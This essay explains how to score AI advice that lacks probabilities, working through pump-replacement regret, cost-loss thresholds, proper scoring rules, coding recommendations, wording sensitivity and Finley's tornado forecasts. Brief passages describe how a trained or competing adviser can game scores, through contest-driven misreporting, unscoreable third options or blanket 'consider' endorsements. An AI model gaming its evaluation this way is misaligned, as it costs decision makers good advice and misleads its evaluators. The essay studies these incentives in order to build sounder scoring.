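# How to score AI advice that comes without probabilities

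## What a recommendation commits an adviser to

People ask AI systems what to do as well as what is true. When someone describes a job offer, a medicine or a noisy machine to a chatbot, it often answers with plain advice ("take it", "leave it for now") and no probability. Scoring advice means comparing it with what later happened and giving it a number, so that advisers' records can be compared. The standard scoring methods come from weather forecasting and statistics, and they require a probability. To score advice without one, the scorer must first treat each recommendation as a decision, or a bet, with definite stakes.

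People often ask AI for advice. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic researchers sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users. They classed about 38,000 of those, roughly 6%, as people asking what they should do in their own lives. Over half of these concerned health or careers. The researchers graded the answers for sycophancy, meaning undue agreement or praise, which a grader can judge from the text alone. They could not tell from the transcripts how people acted on the advice, and they list how to measure good guidance as an open question.

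From here on, "the adviser" means the AI system (or person) that gives the recommendation and receives the score. "The decision maker" means the person who gets the advice, chooses what to do and bears the result. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a research group's draft guidance for AI models, makes the same distinction. It describes the model as an adviser, "not a decision-maker", but says it should give a recommendation when the user wants one and has supplied enough context.

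### Why "70% likely" is easier to score

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. The Brier score squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The penalty is therefore 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. One day is too little to judge a forecaster by, but the average penalty over a few hundred days separates good forecasters from bad ones.

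Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would do better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is lowest when q = p. Saying 90% while believing 70% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25.

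A scoring rule is proper if the adviser gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if only the honest report achieves this. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, state the definition for penalties, where lower is better, but it also applies to scores where higher is better.

"Replace the pump" contains no q to put into the formula. Treating it as a forecast of certain failure would attribute to the adviser a claim it never made. Marking it right if the pump fails and wrong if the pump holds is no better, because replacing a pump that would have held can be sensible when a breakdown is expensive. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) makes this point with the example of an umbrella. Carrying one on a day that turns out dry isn't necessarily a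 bad decision. It was the right decision if it was the best choice given the forecast and how bad it would be to get soaked or to carry an umbrella needlessly.

### The pump

Take a pump that has started to vibrate. Replacing it now costs 10. Leaving it costs nothing if it holds until the next planned shutdown and 50 if it fails in service. The units could be thousands of dollars. Assume that a new pump will not fail in that time, and that engineers who strip down a removed pump can tell whether it would have failed, so that the outcome comes to light either way. (Real advice often lacks this convenience, since acting on it can hide what would have happened otherwise.)

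Regret is the cost of the recommended action minus the cost of the action that turned out best.

| Advice | Pump would have failed | Pump would have held |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it | cost 10, regret 0 | cost 10, regret 10 |
| Leave it | cost 50, regret 40 | cost 0, regret 0 |

A missed failure has a regret of 40, not 50, because someone with perfect foresight would still have spent 10 on the replacement. The stakes are the two regrets, 10 for acting needlessly and 40 for failing to act.

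Let p be the probability that the pump fails if left alone. Replacing it has an expected regret of 10 × (1 − p), and leaving it has an expected regret of 40 × p. Replacing it is better when 40p > 10(1 − p), which rearranges to p > 10/(10 + 40), so the threshold probability is 0.2. At a 30% chance of failure, the expected regrets are 7 for replacing and 12 for leaving, so replacing the pump is better even though it probably would not have failed.

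Meteorologists call this arithmetic the cost-loss model. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) gives the general form. If protection costs C and an unprotected event costs L, a false alarm has regret C, a miss has regret L − C, and the user should act only when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. The average regret over many cases is the extra cost per case of following the forecasts instead of perfect ones. A single regret of 10 is weak evidence against an adviser, but an average of 10 across a hundred pumps is strong evidence, because replacing every pump without any advice would give an average regret of at most 10.

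The threshold depends on the costs, not on how likely the event is. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the choice is whether to send an answer for review before releasing it. A fault probability of 0.30 justifies review if review costs 0.20 of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 0.40. Similarly, if the price of replacing the pump doubles to 20, the threshold rises to 0.4, so an adviser that still puts the risk at 30% should change its advice from "replace it" to "leave it".

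### What the advice then implies

Given these stakes, "replace it" implies that the adviser puts the risk of failure above 20%, and "leave it" implies that they put it below 20%. A scorer treats the recommendation as a bet on that belief, called the implied commitment. The recommendation implies nothing more precise, so an adviser who puts the risk at 21% and one who puts it at 95% both say "replace it" and earn the same score on the same pump.

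Hullman and colleagues state the general principle that a scoring rule determines what an action means by setting the range of beliefs for which that action is best. In one of their examples, an experimenter asks people whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Under one payoff scheme, booking earns 0.5 if the flight is punctual and loses 1 if it is late, while declining loses 0.5 if the flight is punctual and earns 0.8 if it is late. Declining is then the better choice when the probability of delay is above about 36%. Under a simpler scheme that deducts 0.5 for either mistake, the threshold is 50%. Someone who thinks a delay is 40% likely should therefore decline the flight under the first scheme and book it under the second. An analyst who pays people by one scheme and judges them by the other will count correct decisions like these as mistakes.

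Dawid and Musio show that any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule, which scores a reported probability by the loss from whichever action is best at that probability. The rule is proper because an adviser who misreports can only move the choice to an action it considers no better. For the pump, the rule scores every report above 0.2 by the regret of replacing it and every report below 0.2 by the regret of leaving it. The rule is not strictly proper, because an adviser who believes 30% gets the same score for saying 90%. Scoring a recommendation by its regret is therefore the same as scoring a probability with a rule that distinguishes probabilities only by which side of the threshold they fall on.

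The economist Charles Manski worked out what a researcher learns from a survey when people answer yes or no about their own future (*The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, 1989). If a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" count equally, a "yes" places the probability at one half or more and a "no" at one half or less. If everyone's probability were 0.51, all of them would say yes and only about half would do what they predicted, though no one would have predicted badly. Survey results can still violate these bounds. Of the women in an American fertility survey who said they intended to have their next child within two years, 41% did, which Manski counts as a violation.

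However, this is a violation only if the threshold is one half. If those women had been answering as one would about the pump, saying yes whenever the chance exceeded 20%, a rate of 41% would have been unremarkable. Judging their answers therefore requires an assumption about how bad each kind of error would be for them.

### One recommendation, many beliefs

Anyone who tries to infer an adviser's beliefs from their advice faces the same difficulty. One adviser might say "Replace it" because they put the risk at 30% and accept the plant's costs. Another might say it because they put the risk at 5% but think a breakdown would cost 250, which lowers the threshold to 0.04. A third might agree that the risk is 30% but say "Leave it" because they think a replacement costs 20. We can infer beliefs from choices only if we already know the stakes, which economists call the identification problem.

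More choices of the same sort do not reveal the adviser's belief, and *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) explains why. An adviser who puts the chance of failure at 30%, and whose regret would be 10 for a needless replacement and 40 for a missed failure, expects a regret of 7 from replacing the pump and 12 from leaving it. So does an adviser who puts the chance at 10% and whose regrets would be about 7.8 and 120. If all their other payoffs differ by the same factors in each state, the two will agree about every option that concerns this pump, including options nobody has thought of yet. This kind of rescaling works for any two beliefs, as long as neither rules out any outcome.

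Tsakas illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think his recovery is 90% likely. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, she must think his recovery is only 75% likely.

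The reverse inference, from choices to what people want, fails for the same reason. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) considers the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Experimenters had taken the frequent even splits as evidence that proposers want to be fair. Manski combines two possible motives, selfish and fair, with three possible expectations about which offers the other player will accept. A selfish proposer who expects the other player to reject low offers proposes the same even split as a fair-minded one, and four of the six combinations produce that split.

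So one of the two unknowns has to come from somewhere else. Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities. Doctors can instead ask for the threshold. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) note in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% or more, but not below, must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This is the same ratio as the pump's stakes, 40 to 10, but here it is worked out from the threshold. When advice comes without a probability, the practical course is to fix or elicit the stakes before the outcome is known.

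It is better still if the adviser knows the costs. Tilmann Gneiting found the same need in single-number forecasts. In a simulation in his *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), a statistician who knew how an asset's value was generated competed with a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day. Judged by average absolute error, the pessimist won narrowly, 0.96 to 0.97, because the statistician had forecast the mean and that measure favours the median. When the statistician knew the measure in advance, the error fell to 0.86. An adviser who has to guess the costs is like the statistician who didn't know the measure, and its regret mixes poor judgement about pumps with wrong guesses about costs. It takes an experiment to find out whether a language model changes its advice when it is told the costs.

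Scoring advice this way doesn't require a language model to hold beliefs as a person does. Tsakas notes that much of decision theory treats a belief as a parameter in a model of choice, without asking whether it exists in anyone's head. An implied commitment is the same kind of parameter. The scorer treats the recommendation as a bet at the given stakes and scores the adviser on that bet, regardless of what happened inside the system.

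### Scoring to rank, and scoring to pay or train

A score can measure an adviser's performance or give the adviser an incentive. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of elicitation methods, quotes Matheson and Winkler's 1976 version of this distinction, in which scoring rules can encourage an assessor to be honest or measure how good the stated probabilities were. If a researcher scores old transcripts to see which of two models gave better maintenance advice, and the result doesn't affect either model, neither had an incentive to tailor its advice to the score. Paying an adviser by its score, or training a model to raise its score, creates that incentive, and the adviser can then benefit from any advice that scores well without being good.

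Ranking is harmless only while nothing depends on the rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe an event is 80% and 90% likely, with a prize for the better Brier score. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports more than 90% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%. The prize therefore gives her a reason to misreport, even though the Brier score is strictly proper.

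The same problem arises with advice about the pump. Suppose two advisers both put the risk of failure at 30%, and the one whose advice has the lower regret wins a contract, with ties settled by a coin toss. If the rival says "replace it", an adviser who agrees has a 50% chance of winning. An adviser who says "leave it" wins if the pump holds, which has a 70% chance. The contract therefore rewards advice with an expected regret of 12 over advice with an expected regret of 7, and the decision maker bears the difference. A leaderboard that decides which model a company buys creates the same incentive.

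The schemes that build on this groundwork differ mainly in where the stakes come from. With fixed stakes, the scorer sets the two costs beforehand and penalizes each recommendation by its regret. With stated stakes, the adviser also hears those costs before it answers, so both sides use the same threshold. With chosen stakes, the adviser picks how much to risk on its own recommendation, which conveys some of the confidence that a bare "replace it" leaves out. A share rule pays the adviser in proportion to what the decision maker gains by following the advice. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes a related arrangement, in which a payment on top of the expert's existing interest in the decision makes honest reporting the expert's best policy. When the advice is prose with no clear "do" or "don't", a human or machine reader can turn it into a probability or a choice,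 which the scorer then treats as the adviser's own.

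## Recording what was recommended before the outcome is known

Before anyone can score a recommendation, someone has to decide what it was. "Replace the pump" is clear, but a chatbot's advice often lists several options with conditions and ends by telling the user to ask a professional. Once the outcome is known, readers can interpret the same text as a warning if the pump failed or as reassurance if it kept working. The remedy is to code the advice into a fixed entry, called the scored record, before anyone knows the outcome.

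### How to fill in the record

The coder can be a person or a language model and works from the advice and the question that prompted it, preferably without knowing which adviser wrote it.

1. State the action as something the decision maker can do and others can check. "Replace the pump" qualifies, and "take the vibration seriously" doesn't.
2. Name the alternative, meaning what the decision maker would otherwise do. For the pump, that is leaving it in service until the planned shutdown.
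3. List the conditions, and mark whether the user supplied each one or the adviser added it.
4. Set the deadline by which the event must happen to count. If the advice gives none, apply one rule to every adviser, such as the next planned shutdown.
5. Grade the strength of the wording on a short scale, for example: rejected, mentioned, offered as an option, recommended.
6. Define the outcome, who will establish it, and what to do if nobody can.

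Regret compares the advice with the recorded alternatives, so the score depends on which alternatives are recorded. Suppose the plant could also have prevented the failure by fitting a new bearing for 3. Advice to replace a pump that would have failed has a regret of 0 if the only recorded alternative is leaving the pump as it is, but 7 if the new bearing is also recorded.

Conditions are harder to record, because advisers often add them without being asked. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, split shopping advice into the facts the user stated, the assumptions the model added, hard requirements, preferences, the products considered and the final pick. They list 19 types of error in six categories: extracting facts, attributing beliefs, forming requirements and preferences, building a list of candidates, filtering it and ranking what remains. In one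 example, a user needs a car with at least six seats, and the model notes this correctly but then filters for at least five. They also distinguish never naming a suitable car from naming one and wrongly ruling it out. The most useful distinction for a scored record is between stated facts and added assumptions. If an adviser says the pump can wait because the plant will have a spare, but nobody at the plant mentioned one, the coder should record the spare as the adviser's own condition.

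This coding requires a person or program that understands the text. One of Hallak and colleagues' automatic checks looks for unsupported facts by matching the answer's words and numbers against the request. It flagged 59% to 99% of answers, depending on the model, and the researchers warn that it can flag a fair paraphrase.

Whether advice looks good or useless can depend on the deadline for scoring it. Bowles, Duch and Sorescu (2026), in *Talking to Digital Twins*, had a language model imitate 81 social-media accounts that discuss stocks, and asked each imitation almost daily for its view of large American companies. For each stock, they subtracted the share of "sell" answers from the share of "buy" answers. When the difference was ten percentage points higher, the stock returned no more over the next day but about 0.4 percentage points more over ten days.

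Bowles and colleagues also archived every answer before the period over which they measured returns. If someone asks a model today about last year's market, its answer may already reflect what happened. The same is true of old pump cases if the failure reports were public, so it is safest for the scorer to record and timestamp each answer as the model gives it.

A recorded recommendation can't be scored if the outcome is defined too vaguely to check. Hallak and colleagues took 3,129 car recommendations for users who had asked for a particular drivetrain or transmission, and checked whether the recommended car had it. They could confirm that 356 did and 34 didn't. The other 2,739 were unknown or fell into other categories, largely because the check needed the exact version of the car and evidence for the right market. Changing the definition of success also changed the result. GPT-5's recommendations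 matched the top-ranked suggestion from online replies 6.8% of the time, and any suggestion in those replies 24.8% of the time.

### One paragraph of pump advice, coded twice

Suppose the plant tells an adviser that a replacement costs 10 and a failure in service costs 50, that the vibration reading is 6 millimetres per second, and that the next planned shutdown is six weeks away. The adviser replies:

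> The vibration could be early bearing wear, though pumps often run for months like this. I'd monitor it daily, and consider replacing it if the reading goes above 7 mm/s or if an unplanned stop would be very costly for you. I'd have a qualified engineer confirm before you act.

Two careful coders could produce these records.

| Field | "Leave it" coding | "Replace it" coding |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Keep the pump running and take daily readings | Replace the pump now |
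| Alternative | Replace it now | Keep it running until the shutdown |
| Conditions | Replace it if a reading exceeds 7 mm/s | None open: the plant had already said that a stop costs five times as much as a replacement |
| Deadline | Planned shutdown, six weeks | Planned shutdown, six weeks |
| Strength | Recommended ("I'd monitor it") | Offered as an option ("consider replacing it") |
| Outcome | Failure in service, or engineers find that the pump would have failed | Failure in service, or engineers find that the pump would have failed |

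Both coders leave out the sentence about the engineer, on the assumption that this adviser ends every answer with it.

Suppose the readings stay at 6. If the pump fails in the fourth week, coding the advice as "leave it" gives a regret of 40, and coding it as "replace it" gives 0. If the pump holds, "leave it" gives 0 and "replace it" gives 10. A friendly scorer who chose the coding after seeing the outcome could therefore always give this adviser a regret of 0. If the pump has a 30% chance of failing, a hostile scorer who did the same would give the adviser an expected regret of 19, although neither coding on its own gives an expected regret above 12.

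The "leave it" coding also needs a log of the readings, because conditional advice is a rule for acting and the scorer has to apply it to the readings to find out what it would have cost. If the vibration passes 7 in the second week and the plant then replaces a pump that was going to fail, the advice has cost 10 and its regret is 0.

"Replace it" is probably the more accurate coding, since the adviser knew the costs. But a plant manager in a hurry could easily read the advice as "monitor it", and the manager is the one acting on it. A tie-break rule settles this, for instance by counting any condition the user's own message already satisfies as satisfied. The scorer should write the rule down first and apply it to every adviser.

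### Three rules in use

Researchers have already written coding rules for advice in free text, mostly for other purposes. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, needed to know which of two actions a model recommended in each of about 2,300 everyday dilemmas. They used a second language model as a judge, giving it the user's message, the reply and short descriptions of both actions. The judge returned 1 or 2 for the action the reply favoured, even if the reply discussed both, and 0 for a neutral reply, a refusal or a third option.

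This rule assumes that there are only two possible actions and that the reply recommends one of them. To get a clear recommendation, the researchers told the models to answer in at most two sentences and recommend exactly one action. Without that instruction, most models frequently replied that both options were possible. Even with it, the judge could not classify 4% of the replies. The judge's labels matched the researchers' own in all 100 cases they checked, but those were short replies that committed to an action, which are much easier to code than the pump paragraph. For that paragraph, the judge could return "leave it", because monitoring keeps the pump in service, or 0, because monitoring with a trigger is arguably a third option.

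An adviser can also exploit the rule by recommending a third option. "Get a vibration specialist in" is often sensible advice, but it can never count against the adviser if the scorer leaves out every 0. The scorer can prevent this by forcing a choice, but the adviser's answer may then differ from what ordinary users hear.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule about disclaimers. The paper tests whether AI search assistants will recommend particular products or services. Its judge counts an answer as an endorsement if it presents the product or service as a legitimate choice, whatever warnings surround it. The judge's prompt includes "Consider X for managing Y (discuss with your doctor first)" as an example of endorsement.

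The rule is based on the assumption that people act on the name and skip the warning. That is sensible when the danger is a useless supplement, because missing an endorsement is then worse than finding one that isn't there. It also stops an adviser from escaping blame for a bad recommendation by adding "consult a professional". But the rule counts "consider" as a recommendation, and an adviser can say "consider" about every option. In the pump paragraph, the judge would find an endorsement of replacing the pump, and probably one of leaving it too if the scorer asked. The adviser could later point to whichever turned out well. A scorer who borrows this rule should ask the judge which of the options the adviser endorsed, and accept only one answer.

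Chen and colleagues have a second, graded judge that separates these cases better. It scores from 0 to 1 how far an answer has moved from a reference answer towards the promoted product. A neutral mention scores 0.25, a hedged option alongside the standard advice scores 0.5, and a primary recommendation scores 0.75. "Consider replacing it" would score around 0.5, so the scorer has to state in advance whether 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

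Coders should treat disclaimers and "consider" differently, and one way to tell them apart is to check the adviser's other answers. If the adviser ends every answer with "have an engineer confirm", the phrase gives no information about this pump and the coder can drop it. If the adviser adds the phrase for only one pump in ten, it may be the actual advice.

A third approach turns recommendations into numbers. Bowles and colleagues record each view of a stock on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, with cutoffs of 65 for a buy and 35 for a sell. If an adviser gives only a word, a scorer might put SELL at 25, HOLD at 50 and BUY at 75, which places each word in the right band. This assumes BUY and SELL are equally far from HOLD, and that BUY means the same thing from every adviser.

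Reading those numbers as probabilities would be a bad mistake for the pump. Suppose a scorer codes "replace it" as a 75% chance of failure and "leave it" as 25%, and then applies the Brier score. An adviser who puts the risk at 30% expects a penalty of about 0.41 for saying "replace it" and 0.21 for saying "leave it". At the plant's costs, replacing the pump is the better advice, so the scorer would be rewarding the worse answer. HOLD would get a penalty of 0.25, which is also lower than the penalty for the right answer. HOLD also has no equivalent here, since a pump that nobody replaces stays in service.

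None of the three rules records conditions separately, so an adviser can attach a condition that the code omits. Advice to "leave it running, provided the bearing is sound" gets the code "leave it". If the pump then fails because of the bearing, the adviser can say that the condition didn't hold. But if nobody could have inspected the bearing without stripping the pump, the advice amounted to "leave it unless it is going to fail". A workable rule is to accept a condition only if the decision maker could have checked it before having to act, and otherwise to score the advice as unconditional.

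### Hardening, and the paraphrase test

In the theoretical paper *Beyond Self-Resolution* (July 2026), Della Penna uses "hardening" to mean converting an adviser's written report into an official record. An institution that pays advisers for reports publishes a rulebook covering which claims are admissible, what the institution wants and how it pays. A "hardener" applies the rulebook to each report to produce the record. In the ideal version, the decision, the score and the payment depend on the report only through that record. People can still read persuasive but unsupported language in the report, but it does not become official evidence.

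Let h(r) be the record that the hardener makes from report r, and φ(s) the record that a truthful adviser with information s ought to produce. A report is faithful if h(r) = φ(s). An adviser with information s can write many faithful reports that differ in length and tone. Della Penna shows that swapping one for another doesn't change the decision, the score or the payment.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it doesn't show that any real coder behaves this way, but it is useful as a requirement that a scorer can test. For example, the scorer can code "replace the pump this week" and "I wouldn't run that pump past Friday, swap it out", then compare the records. If they differ, the adviser's score depends on style. The scorer should also test changes in meaning, such as adding "if you have a spare" to the first version, because a hardener that returned "replace" for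 every text would pass the paraphrase test.

Human coders also need to be tested, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a good way to do it. For a study of which AI advisers people prefer, the researchers had a language model write replies that each recommended an assigned decision for an assigned reason. Annotators who hadn't seen the assigned labels had to identify both the decision and the reason at least 85% of the time. The accuracy of annotators who shared the values in a reply also had to be within 5% of the accuracy of those who didn't. This second requirement is worth copying, because an engineer who would have replaced the pump anyway may read hedged advice as agreement. The design also shows why the record should keep the action separate from the reasons, since two advisers can recommend the same action for quite different reasons.

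Della Penna acknowledges that hardening can throw away useful nuance. The trigger at 7 mm/s may be the most valuable part of the pump paragraph, and a record with room only for "replace" or "leave" would omit it. A good record also doesn't help much if the judge that assigns the score reads the original text too, because the adviser's wording can then influence the judge.

### Asking again in other words

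Even if the coder makes no mistakes, an AI adviser may give different advice when a question is reworded. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested one narrow change of wording in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They described 240 decisions in health, finance, education and careers, and law and consumer rights. They gave each decision a 20, 40, 60 and 80% chance of a good outcome, and expressed each chance neutrally, as a gain ("80% chance of success") and as a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding"), which made 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain in a fixed format, so no coder had to interpret their answers.

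Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of the 6,644 cases. Rates ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models. But 98.1% of the changes were to or from "uncertain", and the models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change, in 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain".

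How much this matters therefore depends on how the scorer codes "uncertain". If it counts as no recommendation, rewording the question changes the answer in nearly a third of cases, and most of those changes affect whether there is a recommendation to score. If it counts as advice not to act, the 1,301 changes from "uncertain" to "no" no longer count, and the share of cases with a change falls to between 11% and 13%. The second treatment is right for the pump if the plant would leave it running when undecided.

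A scorer who writes the questions can avoid much of this instability by putting the probabilities into one standard form. When Zhang and colleagues did this in a smaller test that also repeated each question, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. A scorer who works from real conversations can't standardize the questions, and should expect some of the differences between advisers to come from how their users phrased them.

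Zhang and colleagues also had three people rate 140 pairs of written explanations for "directiveness", or how firmly the text pushes a course of action. Their agreement was only 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The models' own ratings of how strongly they supported an action were a poor substitute, correlating at only 0.31 with the human ratings. The raters' low agreement is a good reason to grade strength coarsely. Coders can usually agree on which of two actions a clear reply recommends, but a score that depended on the difference between "fairly firm" and "firm" would largely reflect who coded the reply.

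Repeating a question word for word is the easier test, but it can be falsely reassuring. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas, a model's repeated answers mostly agreed more than 90% of the time, even where people were evenly split. *Same Person, Different Advice*, an October 2026 audit by Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, shows what this test misses. A survey had asked American households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers, and 41% of people chose a different answer the second time. The researchers built two profiles for each of 800 households, identical except for that answer, and asked seven recent models what percentage of the household's savings should be in stocks.

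Replacing a household's risk answer from one year with its answer from the other moved the recommended share by an average of 10.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16.3 for Mistral Large 4, with the other models in between. These averages include households that gave the same answer both times. Where the answer had changed, the share moved by 24 to 35 points. Asking the identical question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Rewriting the prompt in three other ways barely changed the size of the swing, so the swing came from the risk answer.

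Unlike the gain and loss wordings, the two profiles contain different information, and an adviser should respond to a client's attitude to risk. Some clients will have changed their minds, particularly with a financial crisis between the two interviews. But part of the change is noise in the client's answers, which carries into the advice and makes it harder to score. The same problem arises in a plant when one operator calls the vibration "a slight rattle" and another calls it "shaking badly". The record should therefore store exactly what the user told the adviser, and a comparison of two advisers should give both the same description.

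An adviser can also reduce the noise by asking a clarifying question. In a scripted test, Bakshi and colleagues let the models ask the client one. When the client then corrected the earlier answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a real change. A scorer who allows only one reply will miss this effect and may code a sensible question as a failure to recommend anything.

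The scorer still has to turn several answers into one score. Suppose an adviser says "replace it" under seven wordings of the pump question and "leave it" under three. Averaging over all ten gives a regret of 12 if the pump would have failed and 7 if it would have held, which is what a plant should expect if it asks once in a randomly chosen wording. Scoring only the majority answer gives 0 if the pump would have failed and 10 if it would have held, the same scores as for an adviser that said "replace it" every time. The average is better when users will ask only once, and the majority answer is fair if the product asks several times and reports the most common reply.

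## Setting the stakes: scoring "do" and "don't" by the cost of each error

To score a recommendation by its regret, the scorer needs to know what happened and the stakes, meaning how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Some outcomes come to light only if someone follows the advice, and scoring those takes other methods. For the pump, inspection shows what happened whether or not the plant follows the advice, so the scorer only has to set the stakes.

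### The two-error score

Only the ratio of the two regrets matters when comparing advisers. Doubling both regrets doubles every adviser's total without changing the ranking, so the scorer can divide each regret by the sum of the two. For the pump, regrets of 10 and 40 become 0.2 and 0.8. The 0.2 is also the threshold probability, since both equal 10/(10 + 40).

In general, if t is the threshold probability, the penalty is t for a false alarm (advice to act when the event would not have happened) and 1 − t for a miss (advice not to act when the event does happen). Correct advice gets no penalty. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, use the same penalties as in the pump example, 0.2 and 0.8, for a river level at which the people of an imaginary town consider a missed flood four times as bad as a false alarm.

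The proof that this score is proper takes a few lines. Suppose the adviser believes the event has probability p.

- Advising action has an expected penalty of t(1 − p).
- Advising against it has an expected penalty of (1 − t)p.
- Subtracting the second from the first gives t − tp − p + tp, which is t − p.

Advising action is therefore better when p is above t and worse when p is below it. The same rule determines whether the decision maker should act, so an adviser can't improve its expected score by recommending anything other than what it thinks best for them.

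At a belief of 0.3, the expected penalties are 0.14 for "replace it" and 0.24 for "leave it", which are the earlier regrets of 7 and 12 divided by 50. "Replace it" has the lower expected penalty even though it will be right less often. If 30 of a hundred such pumps would fail, leaving them all is right 70 times, with a total regret of 1,200, while replacing them all is right 30 times, with a total regret of 700.

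The difference t − p also measures how much the adviser loses by giving the wrong advice. At a belief of 21%, saying "leave it" adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, or 0.5 in the plant's units. At 90%, it adds 0.7, or 35. The plant's expected loss rises by the same amounts, so the adviser has the most reason to be careful when a mistake would harm the plant most. But the score doesn't reward an adviser for telling a 40% risk from a 90% one, and a plant that can replace only one of its five vibrating pumps this week needs to know the difference.

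### Finley's tornadoes

Counting the share of correct answers treats both errors as equally bad, which is the same as setting t to one half. In 1884, meteorologists argued about the consequences of scoring forecasts this way. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions would favour tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results for March to May.

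| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes a letter that *Science* printed that August, which made the same complaint and called such a forecaster "an ignoramus in tornado studies".

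The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied in November with a short paper that included a formula for the average profit per forecast. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* gives the formula as a fixed profit times the number of correct warnings, minus a fixed loss times the number of false alarms, all divided by the number of forecasts. For Finley, that is (28 × profit − 72 × loss)/2,803. Never forecasting a tornado earns zero, so Finley's forecasts were worth having if the profit from a correct warning was more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times the loss from a false alarm.

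Peirce's formula and the two-error score always rank forecasters of the same season the same way. If a correct warning gains 1 − t and a false alarm loses t, the most anyone could have gained from the 51 tornadoes is 51(1 − t). Finley's total profit is that maximum minus his total penalty. The maximum is the same for everyone who forecasts that season, so the forecaster with the lowest penalty has the highest profit.

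Finley's total penalty is 72t + 23(1 − t), while someone who never forecasts a tornado has a penalty of 51(1 − t). Finley does better when t is below 0.28, which is also the share of his tornado forecasts that came true. For a user with the pump's stakes, his penalty is 32.8 against 40.8. With equal stakes it is 47.5 against 25.5, so never forecasting a tornado does better. If t is below about 0.009, a user does better to take shelter every day than to follow Finley's forecasts. His forecasts were therefore useful to people whose thresholds lay between roughly 1% and 28%, which probably includes most people who have a cellar to shelter in.

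Peirce also proposed a measure that doesn't require deciding how bad each error is. It takes the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51) and subtracts the share of tornado-free cases in which he raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which gives 0.52. Any constant forecast scores zero. Ebert and Milne argue that this is the only skill score in the literature adequate for rare and severe events. However, it still weights the two errors unequally. Each miss lowers the score by 1/51 and each false alarm by 1/2,752, so a miss counts 54 times as much. This implies forecasting a tornado whenever its probability exceeds 1.8%, which is how often tornadoes occurred.

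Taggart and colleagues object to such scores because they reward a warning whenever the risk is above average, which can produce many false alarms when the event is rare. At the plant, if 2% of pumps fail, an adviser trained on Peirce's skill measure should recommend replacing any pump with a 3% risk, even though the expected regret is 9.7 for replacing it and 1.2 for leaving it in place. The measure is a good test of whether an adviser can tell risky pumps from safe ones, but the plant should not use it to set anyone's pay.

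### Avoid, caution, go ahead

Advice often has more than two grades. Peirce saw that scoring such advice would require someone to assign "relative values or measures to the different kinds of mistakes". He wrote that he had a solution, but *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) notes that Peirce did not present it or say where to find it.

Taggart and colleagues, at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, offer one in their FIRM (fixed risk multicategorical) score. The service's designer chooses the cutoffs between grades, a weight for each cutoff, and a risk parameter that sets how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *The FIxed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) Score*, a tutorial for the open-source software package `scores`, uses a wind warning service as an example. The gale cutoff is 34 knots, with a weight of 2, and the storm cutoff is 48 knots, with a weight of 1. The risk parameter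 is 0.7. If a sailor asks an adviser whether to take a boat out, the three grades become "go ahead", "caution" and "avoid".

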